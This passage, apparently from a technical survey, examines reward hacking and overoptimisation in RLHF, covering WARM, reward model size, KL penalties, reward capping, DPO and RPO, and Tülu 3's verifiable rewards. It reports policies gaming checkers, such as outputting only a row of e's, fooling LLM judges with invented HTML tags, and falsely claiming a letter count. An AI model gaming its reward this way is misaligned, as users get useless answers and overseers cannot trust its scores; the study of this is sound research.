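In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested WARM on a bias they had planted. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that kept mentioning "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. It did not favor the word itself, and when two answers were otherwise similar, it chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time.

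The preference pairs still linked the word "AI" with quality. Only the preferred answer mentioned it in 41.21% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. An ordinary reward model trained on these pairs scored the answer with the word higher in 76.9% of otherwise similar pairs. Under PPO, the share of answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 19.4% to 100%.

The researchers repeated the PPO runs with WARM and with two other reward models designed to resist hacking. InfoRM limits how much information about a response the reward model can use, and RRM adds training pairs meant to help the model separate relevant features from irrelevant ones.

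| Reward model | Highest share of answers mentioning "AI" (%) | Win rate against the starting policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100 | Over 90 |
| InfoRM | 59 | 64 |
| RRM | 67 | 70 |

The bias grew fastest with WARM. This fits the p² calculation, because merging weakens features that only some runs learn, and every run had seen thousands of pairs in which the word appeared with the better answer. Merging can filter out inconsistent labels, but these were consistently misleading.

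The answers also improved, so this wasn't reward hacking in the strict sense of making the true objective worse. The reward model wasn't the only cause of the bias. In best-of-n sampling, the bias grew even with four outside reward models that preferred answers without the word, because the answers with the word were better. The bias didn't grow when Hahm and colleagues trained a policy in which the word and quality were unrelated.

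A more realistic test used two ordinary models without the planted link, and an ordinary reward model trained on the biased pairs. The share of answers that mentioned "AI" rose much less, from 10.0% to 21.4% for a Qwen3 model and from 11.0% to 15.0% for a Llama 3.2 model, between the start of PPO and the best checkpoint. Hahm and colleagues say it remains an open question whether the full effect arises in normal training. Their results show that averaged reward models would be a poor defence against such a bias, but not that Gemma 3 or Llama 3 has one.

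### Larger reward models

*Gemma 2* describes a reward model "an order of magnitude larger than the policy". The released policies have about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so the reward model would have roughly 20, 90 or 270 billion, depending on which policy is meant. The report doesn't specify the policy or say whether the team trained more than one reward model.

A larger reward model should make fewer errors of its own. It encodes more facts, so it can better detect a confident false statement, and it can separate features that a smaller model might confuse, such as length and useful detail. But it is trained on the same annotators' judgments, so it can't correct any preference for padding that the annotators share.

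The Gemma Team doesn't present the reward model's size as a precaution against reward hacking, and the report doesn't show how much that size contributed to Gemma 2's high ratings from human users. Besides being larger, the new reward model focused more on conversation than the one for Gemma 1.1, especially over several turns, and the team extended the training data at the same time. The report's ablations cover distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one), network architecture and prompt formatting, but they don't include a policy trained against a smaller reward model.

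Research outside the model reports does vary reward model size. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models led to better policies. In *Helping or Herding?*, larger reward models were more accurate, with accuracy on summaries rising from 65.8% at 220 million parameters to 71.4% at 3 billion. But larger reward models with the same pretraining still overrated each other's selections.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* comes closest to testing the choice made for Gemma 2. Its policies wrote stories, which a separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, rated. When a 4-billion-parameter policy was trained against judges that gave a verdict without reasoning, the five best checkpoints of each run had an average Elo rating of 1467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1513 with 8 billion and 1630 with 14 billion. These ratings aren't on the same scale as the ones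 quoted earlier from this study, because they come from a different pool of comparisons. On the usual Elo scale, checkpoints trained with the largest of these judges would win about 72% of comparisons against those trained with the smallest.

So making a reward model larger can keep improving the policy even after the reward model exceeds the policy in size, although 14 billion parameters is only 3.5 times the size of this policy, well short of the ratio for Gemma 2. Size helped less reliably when the judges reasoned in writing first. In that setting, the 8-billion-parameter judge led to a rating of 1488 and the 14-billion-parameter judge to 1437.

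The study also kept a reasoning judge at 4 billion parameters and varied the size of the policy. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, around step 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. This may be because a more capable policy finds a judge's weaknesses sooner, which would be a good reason to make the reward model larger than the policy. But the study doesn't establish the cause, and larger policies did not show this problem with judges that answered directly.

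### Reward models that reason before scoring

Nvidia's generative reward models are large and produce written reasoning. Nvidia chose the one for Nemotron 3 Nano as a precaution against reward hacking, and it has more than seven times as many parameters as the policy.

The argument for having a reward model explain its scores is that it may detect errors it would miss if it gave only a number. The policy learns only from the final score, however, so that score still has to stay reliable as the policy changes.

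*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* suggests that a more accurate judge does not always train a better policy. At every size, judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs than judges that answered directly. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the direct judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating. Policies trained against reasoning judges also lost more of their gains by the end of training, an average of 130 Elo points compared with 60 for those trained against direct judges.

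Even among reasoning judges, accuracy was a poor guide to how well a judge would train a policy. The researchers saved one judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. This fits the weak link that *RewardBench 2* found between accuracy and PPO results.

This is limited evidence against using reasoning in judges. The two kinds of judge also differed in training, as the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning and the others by supervised fine-tuning. The 32-billion-parameter judge that rated the policies answered directly, so it may have favoured policies trained with similar judges. When a different language model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the policy trained with the direct judge 42 times, close to the 40 expected by chance.

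High ratings could also hide a loss of variety. When the policy and the direct judge had 4 billion parameters each, 94% of the stories from the best-rated checkpoint opened with the same line. The 32-billion-parameter judge compared two stories at a time, so it couldn't penalise a line for appearing in nearly every story.

A reasoning reward model can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba compared models' critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3, which was also part of the training data for Nvidia's reward model. The rate of right choices with flawed critiques was 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. This mismatch was very rare in maths problems, where a guess is seldom right, whereas a guess between two responses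 is right half the time.

These rates are approximate because the team used a language model to check whether each critique matched the human one. On 49 examples the team had labelled by hand, this method was 80% to 94% accurate, depending on the similarity measure.

Nvidia's reward model had to predict two scores and a ranking, which are much harder to guess perfectly than which of two responses is better. But its training reward depended only on these numbers and the format of the answer, so a critique with unsound reasoning could earn the same reward as a sound one if it happened to end in the right numbers.

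To address this, the Alibaba team gave the reward model extra credit when its critique made the same main points as a human critic's, which improved its accuracy. But they found that rewarding recall, the share of the human critic's points that the critique covered, tended to cause reward hacking. A critique can raise its recall by listing every possible complaint, so the team chose a measure that also penalizes irrelevant points.

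## Limits on how far the policy is optimised against the reward model

Averaged or larger reward models still make some errors, which a policy can learn to exploit if it trains against the reward for long enough. Developers can also limit the optimisation itself by penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point (a KL penalty), stopping early, selecting from only a few responses, or training on a fixed set of preference pairs. Touvron and colleagues present Llama 2's KL penalty as a precaution against reward hacking, but Meta and Nvidia give other reasons for most of the limits in Llama 3 and Nemotron-4.

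### Llama 2's KL penalty and early stopping

For PPO, Meta set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.01 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and to 0.005 for the 34- and 70-billion-parameter models. Touvron and colleagues say that earlier projects had also found such a penalty useful. Unlike Lambert and colleagues in their work on Tülu 3, they report no runs without the penalty or with other coefficients. They also don't explain why they used a weaker penalty for the larger models.

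The effect of the penalty coefficient β depends on the scale of the rewards. Meta whitened its rewards, which would give them a standard deviation of about 1. At β = 0.01, the penalty on a policy 100 nats from its starting point would therefore equal about one standard deviation of reward. At β = 0.005, the policy could move 200 nats before the penalty reached that size.

These penalties are mild. The policy that maximises the penalised reward satisfies

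π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of response y and r(y) is its reward. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, a tenth of a standard deviation. At β = 0.01, the fully optimised policy would write the higher-scoring response e^10 times as often, or about 22,000 times. At β = 0.005, the ratio would be about 485 million. It would almost always give the higher-scoring response, even if an irrelevant habit accounted for the whole difference.

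Llama 2 probably never came close to that point, because Meta stopped training after 200 to 400 iterations, or roughly 18 to 37 hours of PPO for the 70-billion-parameter model. The length of the run may have limited the policy as much as the penalty did, but Meta doesn't report how far any policy had moved by the end of training.

Meta decided when to stop training by evaluating the policy on held-out prompts, but it doesn't name the evaluations. Held-out prompts only test whether the policy's gains carry over to questions it hasn't trained on. If Meta scored the answers with the same reward model, a policy that had learned to pad its answers to raise its reward would have scored well on the held-out prompts too.

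### Later experiments with KL penalties

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) tested coefficients including both of Meta's. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with a larger reward model supplying the gold scores. They used a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which works much like PPO but compares each response's reward with the average for its prompt instead of using a value model.

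At β = 0.001, the gold reward collapsed. At β = 0.01, it peaked at a divergence of about 100 and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses dropped towards 50%. By the end, the gold model preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones 21.0% of the time, compared with 15.7% before training.

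The researchers got a much higher final win rate, 60.0%, by keeping β at 0.01 and giving less weight to responses that the reward model might have scored wrongly. For each response, they calculated how small a change to the reward model's final layer would move its score to the other side of the group average. If a tiny change was enough, they reduced or reversed that response's influence on training. This method also collapsed at β = 0.001, so it did not replace the penalty.

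Ono and colleagues' results show that a policy can overoptimise with a KL penalty in place, but we can't conclude from them that Meta's penalty was too weak. Rewards in the two projects had different scales, and multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Ono and colleagues also used a much smaller reward model than Meta did.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison with no penalty, again on small models. The researchers tuned the strength of each method separately. The table gives win rates against reference answers for the preference reward model, and the other results are accuracies on school maths problems.

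| Source of the reward | Policy size (parameters) | Before training (%) | No penalty (%) | KL penalty (%) | Gradient regularisation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Preference reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| LLM judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| LLM judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
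| Answer checker | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Answer checker | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

The KL penalty helped whenever a model supplied the reward. The effect was clearest for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy with an LLM judge. The policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty and rose to 55.5% with one. In the experiments with this judge, the researchers saw policies fool it with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, even though it was given the correct answer. When a program checked the answers, the penalty made no real difference to the larger policy and worsened the smaller one's performance. This fits Ackermann and colleagues' report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo recently dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards.

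Gradient regularisation, the researchers' own method, did best in every row. It assumes that a hacked reward often sits on a sharp peak, where a small change in the response changes the score a lot. It steers the policy towards flatter regions by penalising large gradients. The researchers point out that a reward could also be wrong across a broad, flat region, for example by giving a steady bonus for length, and the method might then favour the error. They didn't observe this problem.

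A KL penalty also treats useful and harmful changes alike. It penalises a policy for moving away from the reference model, whether the policy has learned to give correct answers or to add emojis. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) therefore replaces the token-by-token penalty with a constraint on how responses are distributed in the reward model's internal representation, which leaves the policy freer to change its wording. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge", because it limits the damage from a flawed reward without correcting the flaw. That description fits Llama 2's penalty, but the penalty is still useful because every developer's reward model has flaws.

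### Capping the reward

Another option is to make very high scores worth little more than fairly high ones. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, subtract the score of a reference response from the policy's score and pass the difference through the logistic function:

reward = σ(r − r_ref)

A response that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.50, one that scores 1 higher gets 0.73, and one that scores 3 higher gets 0.95. Raising the difference from 3 to 6 adds less than 0.05 to the reward, so the policy has little to gain from extreme scores. But the ranking of responses stays the same, so if the reward model prefers a padded answer to an equally good short one, the padded answer still gets a higher reward.

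Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with PPO and compared several defences after one pass through the data. They used a KL coefficient of 0.005, the same as for Meta's larger models. An LLM judge compared the results with those of the supervised fine-tuned model, with an adjustment for length.

| Training | Win rate, adjusted for length (%) | Average response length | MT-Bench |
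|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 50.0 | 899 | 4.56 |
| PPO, raw reward | 0.1 | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| PPO, standardised reward | 0.03 | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| PPO, ODIN reward model | 0.0 | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| PPO, WARM reward model | 60.7 | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| PPO, reward rescaled between its minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PPO, logistic reward | 70.8 | 1,207 | 5.06 |

With the raw reward, the policy's score kept climbing as its responses became almost useless. Averaging five reward models with WARM helped, but standardising the rewards, which resembles Meta's whitening, didn't. ODIN, which aims to remove the reward for length, produced the longest responses, although its original paper reported good results. In a separate test, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score and improved the win rate. A simple ceiling on the reward did the same.

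These differences would have been smaller with good early stopping. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the logistic reward does little to raise the win rate of a run's best checkpoint. It mainly keeps the policy good for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop at exactly the right moment. When they trained Qwen3-4B, ordinary PPO showed no clear collapse, and the logistic reward made little difference.

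### Selection pressure in rejection sampling

Rejection sampling has no KL penalty. The number of responses sampled per prompt determines how hard the developer optimises against the reward model, and for Llama 3 it was typically between 10 and 30.

In the simple noise model from the first section, a score is true quality plus an independent error. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 30 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected response scores about 2.9 above average. Half of that gain comes from error, so the response's quality is only about 1.4 above average.

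If all the scores are distinct, always choosing the best of n responses gives a distribution that is log n − (n − 1)/n nats from the original, whatever the reward model prefers. The table uses this formula and the same simple model:

| Responses per prompt | Gain in score | Gain in quality | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

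One round of selection therefore optimises only mildly, with a built-in limit that PPO lacks. Going from 30 responses to 100 more than triples the sampling but adds only about 0.3 to quality. Touvron and colleagues plotted the gap between the highest and median reward for up to 100 samples and called it the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best response. That gap is a gain in reward, and in the simple model half of it would disappear when people judged the answers.

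Selection adds up over several rounds. If a policy learned to write answers as good as its previous best of 30, and the developer again chose the best of 30 with the same reward model, the result would be equivalent to choosing the best of 900 answers from the original policy. The score would be 4.5 above the original average, and quality would be 2.3 above it.

Rare exploits can spread much faster than this. The overrated phrase starts out in one response in 100 but appears in 26% of the answers selected from 30. If the policy learns to use the phrase at that rate, nearly every answer selected in the next round will contain it. Training a new reward model each round, as Meta did for Llama 3, can interrupt this process, provided annotators have marked the phrase down in the meantime.

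### Llama 3's filters

Meta's Llama Team also filtered the data from this process. Besides the rules against excess emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, it used two model-based quality scores. The first came from the reward model, and the team counted the top quarter of examples as high quality. For the second, a Llama 3 checkpoint graded general English examples on accuracy, instruction-following and tone, and coding examples on bugs and on whether they did what the user wanted. Only examples with full marks counted as high quality by this second score.

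The two scores had "high disagreement rates", which the team doesn't quantify. The team kept any example that *either* score rated as high quality, because this found the most good examples in an internal test set. This rule is a weak defence against reward hacking, because an inflated score from the reward model is enough to let a bad example through. Requiring both scores to be high would be stricter, but would discard more good data.

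Where the reward model and the Llama grader disagreed, the reward model may have been at fault, the Llama grader may have been wrong, or the two may have measured different things. Examples that the reward model rated highly and the Llama grader rated poorly would have been a good place to look for exploits, but the team doesn't describe any.

The clearest case of a misleading score in the Llama 3 report concerns code. Earlier versions of Llama 3 graded coding answers for correctness and style, and the team kept only those that passed on both. Benchmark performance got worse, mainly because the filter removed too many answers to difficult prompts. The team then revised some of the hardest answers until they passed. The case shows that selecting for a higher score can harm a model even when nothing is optimising against the score. It wasn't reward hacking, because no policy had exploited the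 grader.

### Why Llama 3 used DPO

Each round of Llama 3's post-training consisted of rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. The team had tried PPO and similar algorithms, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following benchmarks such as IFEval. The Llama 3 paper doesn't mention reward hacking as a reason for choosing DPO, so the choice isn't evidence that the team had seen it.

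DPO might still reduce the risk, because the policy can't query a reward model to search for responses the reward model overrates. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this at Nvidia in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*. They treated the Nemotron-4 reward model as the true judge and used it to label responses to 120,000 prompts. They then trained Llama 3 models either with DPO on the labelled pairs or by reinforcement learning against a new reward model trained on those pairs. At 70 billion parameters, the DPO model beat its starting point 81.7% of the time, compared with about 53% for the models trained by reinforcement learning. The new reward model's scores kept rising as the true judge's fell, which Sun and colleagues call reward hacking.

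When reinforcement learning used the true judge directly, the better of two algorithms reached 85.7%, so the weakness lay in the learned reward model. However, DPO doesn't always beat reinforcement learning with a learned reward model. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation experiments, GRPO beat DPO for all four policies, in one case by 82.5% to 71.6%.

In Llama 3's DPO training, the chosen and rejected responses share formatting tokens, such as the one that marks the end of a message, so the loss pushes the probability of these tokens up and down at the same time. The team suspected that this was why models sometimes repeated text at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly, so it left those tokens out of the loss. It also added a supervised loss on the chosen responses, with a weight of 0.2, to stop their probability from falling.

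### Nemotron-4's overfitting under DPO

According to Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, the likelihoods of both the chosen and rejected responses dropped steadily during DPO, even when the chosen response was good, while the gap between the two likelihoods grew. With enough training, the policy tended to overfit, and an improvement on one benchmark, such as MT-Bench, usually came with a decline on another, such as the general knowledge test MMLU.

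The DPO loss can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely, because it depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose training cuts the chosen response to a tenth of its original probability and the rejected one to a thousandth. At β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may not appear anywhere in the preference data.

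Nvidia describes this overtraining but gives no figures for it. It differs from reward hacking in the usual sense because the policy kept fitting a fixed set of pairs more closely after that had stopped helping, rather than exploiting a reward model's score.

To address the problem, Nvidia first added a supervised loss on the chosen responses, as Meta did, and used its reward model to keep only pairs with a good chosen response. It trained on the remaining 160,000 examples for one epoch, and then introduced a new loss.

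### Reward-aware preference optimisation

DPO uses only the order of the two responses, so it treats a near-tie in the same way as a clear win. Nvidia noticed that some rejected responses were only slightly worse than the chosen ones, and that DPO made the policy "unlearn" them anyway. Reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO) uses the size of the difference as well. Write a for the gap that the policy currently assigns to a pair, and b for the gap that the reward model assigns:

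a = β log[π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c)] − β log[π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r)]

b = η(r_c − r_r)

Here y_c and y_r are the chosen and rejected responses, π is the policy, r_c and r_r are the reward model's scores, and η is a scaling factor, which Nvidia set to 1. The loss for the pair is

σ(b) log[σ(b)/σ(a)] + (1 − σ(b)) log[(1 − σ(b))/(1 − σ(a))]

This is the KL divergence between the reward model's probability of preferring the chosen response, σ(b), and the policy's, σ(a). Its derivative with respect to a is σ(a) − σ(b), so training widens the policy's gap until a equals b and narrows it if a exceeds b. The target probability σ(b) is 0.55 for a reward gap of 0.2 and 0.95 for a gap of 3. Sun and colleagues point out that DPO is RPO with an infinite reward gap, so its target is always 1, which no finite policy gap can reach.

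The table gives the strength of the push on each pair, σ(b) − σ(a). The push widens the policy's gap when this value is positive and narrows it when the value is negative.

| Policy's current gap (a) | DPO | RPO, reward gap of 0.2 | RPO, reward gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.05 | +0.45 |
| 0.2 | +0.45 | 0 | +0.40 |
| 1 | +0.27 | −0.18 | +0.22 |
| 3 | +0.05 | −0.40 | 0 |

On the near-tie, DPO's gradient starts out ten times as large as RPO's and never reaches zero. On the clear win, the two losses behave almost identically until the policy's gap approaches 3.

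RPO therefore limits overfitting to the preference pairs, but it relies more on the reward model than DPO does. If the reward model overrates a padded answer by 3 points, RPO trains the policy to prefer that answer strongly. The same error would affect DPO only if it changed which answer in the pair ranked higher.

The limit also applies only within a single round. Nvidia ran three rounds of RPO and used each round's result as the reference model for the next. If every round had met its targets exactly, with the same β and scores, a reward gap of 0.2 per round would have added up to 0.6 relative to the first reference model. Ackermann and colleagues derive the equivalent result for KL penalties, where resetting the reference model i times has the same optimum as dividing β by i. In their experiments, resets improved GRPO in most cases but made little difference to DPO.

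### Nemotron-4's results at each stage

Nvidia is unusual in publishing benchmark scores after every stage of alignment:

| Benchmark | Code fine-tuning | General fine-tuning | DPO | RPO, round 1 | RPO, round 2 | RPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 6.79 | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 72.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 77.6 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
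| HumanEval (code) | 70.7 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval, whole prompts | 46.4 | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| IFEval, single instructions | 53.8 | 71.9 | 72.7 | 84.5 | 86.1 | 86.1 |

DPO slightly improved five of the six scores and lowered MT-Bench by 0.09. This is a much milder trade-off than the one Nvidia describes, presumably because the table covers the run Nvidia kept. The first round of RPO brought the largest gains, especially in instruction-following, where the share of prompts for which the model followed every instruction rose from 61.7% to 78.2%. The three rounds of RPO together improved every benchmark, as Nvidia says, but HumanEval dropped in the second round and MT-Bench in the third.

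The table doesn't isolate how much of this came from the new loss, because RPO also used 300,000 examples, nearly twice as many as DPO, with a looser filter on the chosen responses, and started from the model that DPO had already trained. Sun and colleagues later compared the two losses on the same data, and neither was clearly better. The table gives win rates over the starting model on prompts like those used in training and on prompts from AlpacaEval, a separate benchmark.

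| Policy size (parameters) | Loss | Prompts like those in training (%) | AlpacaEval prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | DPO | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| 8 billion | RPO | 69.1 | 72.8 |
| 70 billion | DPO | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| 70 billion | RPO | 78.7 | 80.9 |

Sun and colleagues had tuned both methods and picked the best checkpoints, so RPO could still degrade less when a developer trains for too long. But given their comparison, the data probably accounted for much of Nemotron-4's improvement. They also found that MT-Bench scores fluctuated so much during training that they hardly showed any learning, which is another reason not to treat the drop from 8.31 to 8.22 as evidence of overoptimisation.

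### Overoptimisation in DPO-type methods

Meta and Nvidia treated the falling probability of chosen responses as a problem to correct. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) question this in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO and two related methods, then used a separate reward model to compare the answers with those of other chatbots. Neither a higher probability for the chosen responses nor a wider gap in probability between chosen and rejected responses reliably led to better answers. For DPO, the widest gaps came with declining quality after about 1,000 steps.

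Their explanation is that a model which gives the chosen responses a very high probability memorises facts better but writes less varied text, and so handles new prompts less well. A modest fall in that probability can therefore be useful. They suggest that the fall has gone too far when the model's choice among its ten most likely next tokens becomes less varied after first becoming more varied, or when those ten tokens together lose probability to unlikely ones. A developer can measure both signs without a reward model. By this account, the falling likelihoods at Nvidia were not necessarily harmful, and the declining benchmark scores are better evidence of overfitting.

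The strength of β also affects overoptimisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) used a gold reward model to score summaries from policies trained with several DPO-type methods. At β = 0.01, every existing method except χ-PO overoptimised. The paper's own method, which adds importance sampling to DPO, avoided this and kept the policy closer to the reference model.

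Meta used a β of 0.1 for Llama 3, while Nvidia searched between 0.0003 and 0.003 for Nemotron-4's DPO stage. Nvidia's range is well below the value at which most methods overoptimised in the summarisation experiment, which may help explain the overfitting Nvidia saw. But Nvidia's learning rate was at most 0.0000003, against 0.00001 for Llama 3, so each update would have moved the policy much less.

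## Checkable rewards and overoptimisation in Tülu 3

DPO and RPO limit how much a policy can gain from a flawed preference score. For the last stage of Tülu 3's training, the Allen Institute for AI replaced preference scores in the reward with programs that check the response. A program that compares a numerical answer with the known solution gives no extra reward for length or a confident tone. The policy still learned to earn the reward without doing what the user had asked, and the Tülu 3 report includes some of these responses.

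### Tülu 3's last training stage

The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 base model on example answers and then trained it with DPO, which had needed far less compute than PPO against a learned reward model. The third stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It does use PPO, but Lambert and colleagues replaced the reward model with a scoring function that gives a reward only for correct answers:

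r = α if the program accepts the response, and 0 otherwise

where α is a fixed positive number. At launch, the method covered maths and precise instructions, and the team planned to extend it to code. In maths, the program checks the final answer. For precise instructions, it checks a constraint attached to the request, such as a word that must appear or a number of paragraphs.

The team still used a learned reward model in this stage, to initialise PPO's value model. Flaws in the value model mostly make learning slower or noisier. They matter less than flaws in the reward, because the policy gets no reward for raising the value estimate.

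The training prompts resemble the benchmarks that measure each skill, so the team warned that the policy could overfit and recommended testing it on those benchmarks at several points during training. The team did this in separate runs on school maths, competition maths and instruction-following prompts. The gains carried over to the benchmark in every configuration, although the team had not yet found the best configuration.

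Those benchmarks use the same kind of check as the reward, so they can't reveal damage elsewhere. Lambert and colleagues say that RLVR improved average performance, "not just one evaluation score at the cost of others". No program rewarded refusals, and the 8-billion-parameter model's refusal rates are consistent with this claim. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the final model refused at least as often as the DPO model in six of seven categories. In the seventh, misinformation, the rate fell from 85.2% to 79.6%. The percentages imply that this category has 54 prompts, so the final model refused three fewer.

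### Responses that satisfy only the constraint

The team read the outputs of its instruction-following runs and found that some policies that had moved far from their starting point gave strange answers. The report shows examples from two settings of β, the coefficient of the KL penalty. In each example, the prompt asks for the length of a pen in centimetres and adds a constraint.

| Constraint | Response at β = 0.01 | Response at β = 0.1 |
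|---|---|---|
| Include "timberlike" and "unconnectedly" | The two words and nothing else | An estimate of 15 to 20 cm, then awkward remarks about each word |
| Use "craspedodromous" 25 times | The word over and over | An explanation of how to measure a pen, and a refusal to repeat the word 25 times |
| Avoid three given words | "30" | About 14 to 15.5 cm |
| Use the letter e 14 times | A row of e's | About 15 cm, and a statement that the letter appears 14 times |
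| Write five paragraphs with dividers between them | "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5", with no other text | The same |

The team says the policy at β = 0.01 overoptimised against the checker and no longer wrote anything meaningful. The stronger penalty helped with four of the five prompts but reduced compliance somewhat, and the empty paragraphs appear in both columns. The statement about the letter e is false because the response contains 15 of them, so a program that required exactly 14 would reject the response. The row of e's would earn the full reward even though it is useless to the user.

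Five responses to one odd request can't establish how often this happened, especially since the request involves measuring a pen, which a language model can't do. But the report's plot of falling benchmark scores shows that something was going wrong, and the responses show one form it took. None of the reports on Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 1 and 2, and Nemotron-4 documents exploitation with both falling benchmark scores and example responses.

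### Why a correct checker can still be exploited

The checker scored these cases correctly. "Timberlike" appears in the first response, and the last one has five paragraphs. But the reward covers only part of the request. A response that ignores the pen loses no reward, and it is often easier to get right, since counting e's is harder while also writing about the pen.

A simple model shows why the KL coefficient matters so much here. Suppose the policy can write two kinds of response. Full answers address the request and try to meet the constraint, and the program accepts 60% of them. Bare answers contain only what the constraint requires, and the program accepts 95%. Assume that the policy can change how often it writes each kind, but can't tell in advance which attempts will pass. With a reward of 1 for a pass, the best policy under the penalty writes each kind in proportion to

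(starting share) × e^(pass rate/β)

If bare answers make up 1% of responses at the start, they make up 25% of the best policy's responses at β = 0.1, 92% at β = 0.05 and nearly all at β = 0.01. These pass rates are invented, and a real policy may stop well short of the optimum, but the model shows how a tenfold cut in β could turn bare answers from occasional responses into the only kind the policy writes. If full answers passed as often as bare ones, the share of bare answers would stay at 1% whatever the penalty, so using constraints that the policy already handles well should do less harm than using ones it finds hard.

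Maths offers much less room for this. A bare number earns the reward only if it is correct, and a correct answer is most of what the user wanted, even if the reasoning is poor. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, argue that in maths the reward and the true objective nearly coincide, "leaving no loophole to exploit". This is slightly overstated, because a checker also accepts lucky guesses. But it fits Ackermann and colleagues' results, in which policies trained with an answer checker did well on school maths without any KL penalty.

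### Repeating the experiment on open checkpoints

*Tülu 3* left open how much quality a policy loses when it trains on constraints. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced IFBench, a benchmark with a wider range of constraints, found the same tendency under GRPO. Models trained on the checker's reward met more constraints but followed the general instruction less well than the models they started from. The paper describes this as a model prioritising the constraint over the rest of the request, and says it could also be called overoptimisation.

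In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), including Hamish Ivison, who had also worked on Tülu 3, measured both sides of the trade-off. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model from its post-DPO checkpoint, along with Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without written reasoning. The 95,373 training prompts combined instructions from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data with one to five checkable constraints. To measure quality, an LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated how well each response answered the request on a scale from 1 to 10.

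The table gives averages over the five set-ups on IFBench. CALIF is the researchers' own method, which adds a bonus to the checker's reward.

| Training | Constraint score (0–100) | Quality of the answer (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Checker's reward only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| Checker's reward with CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

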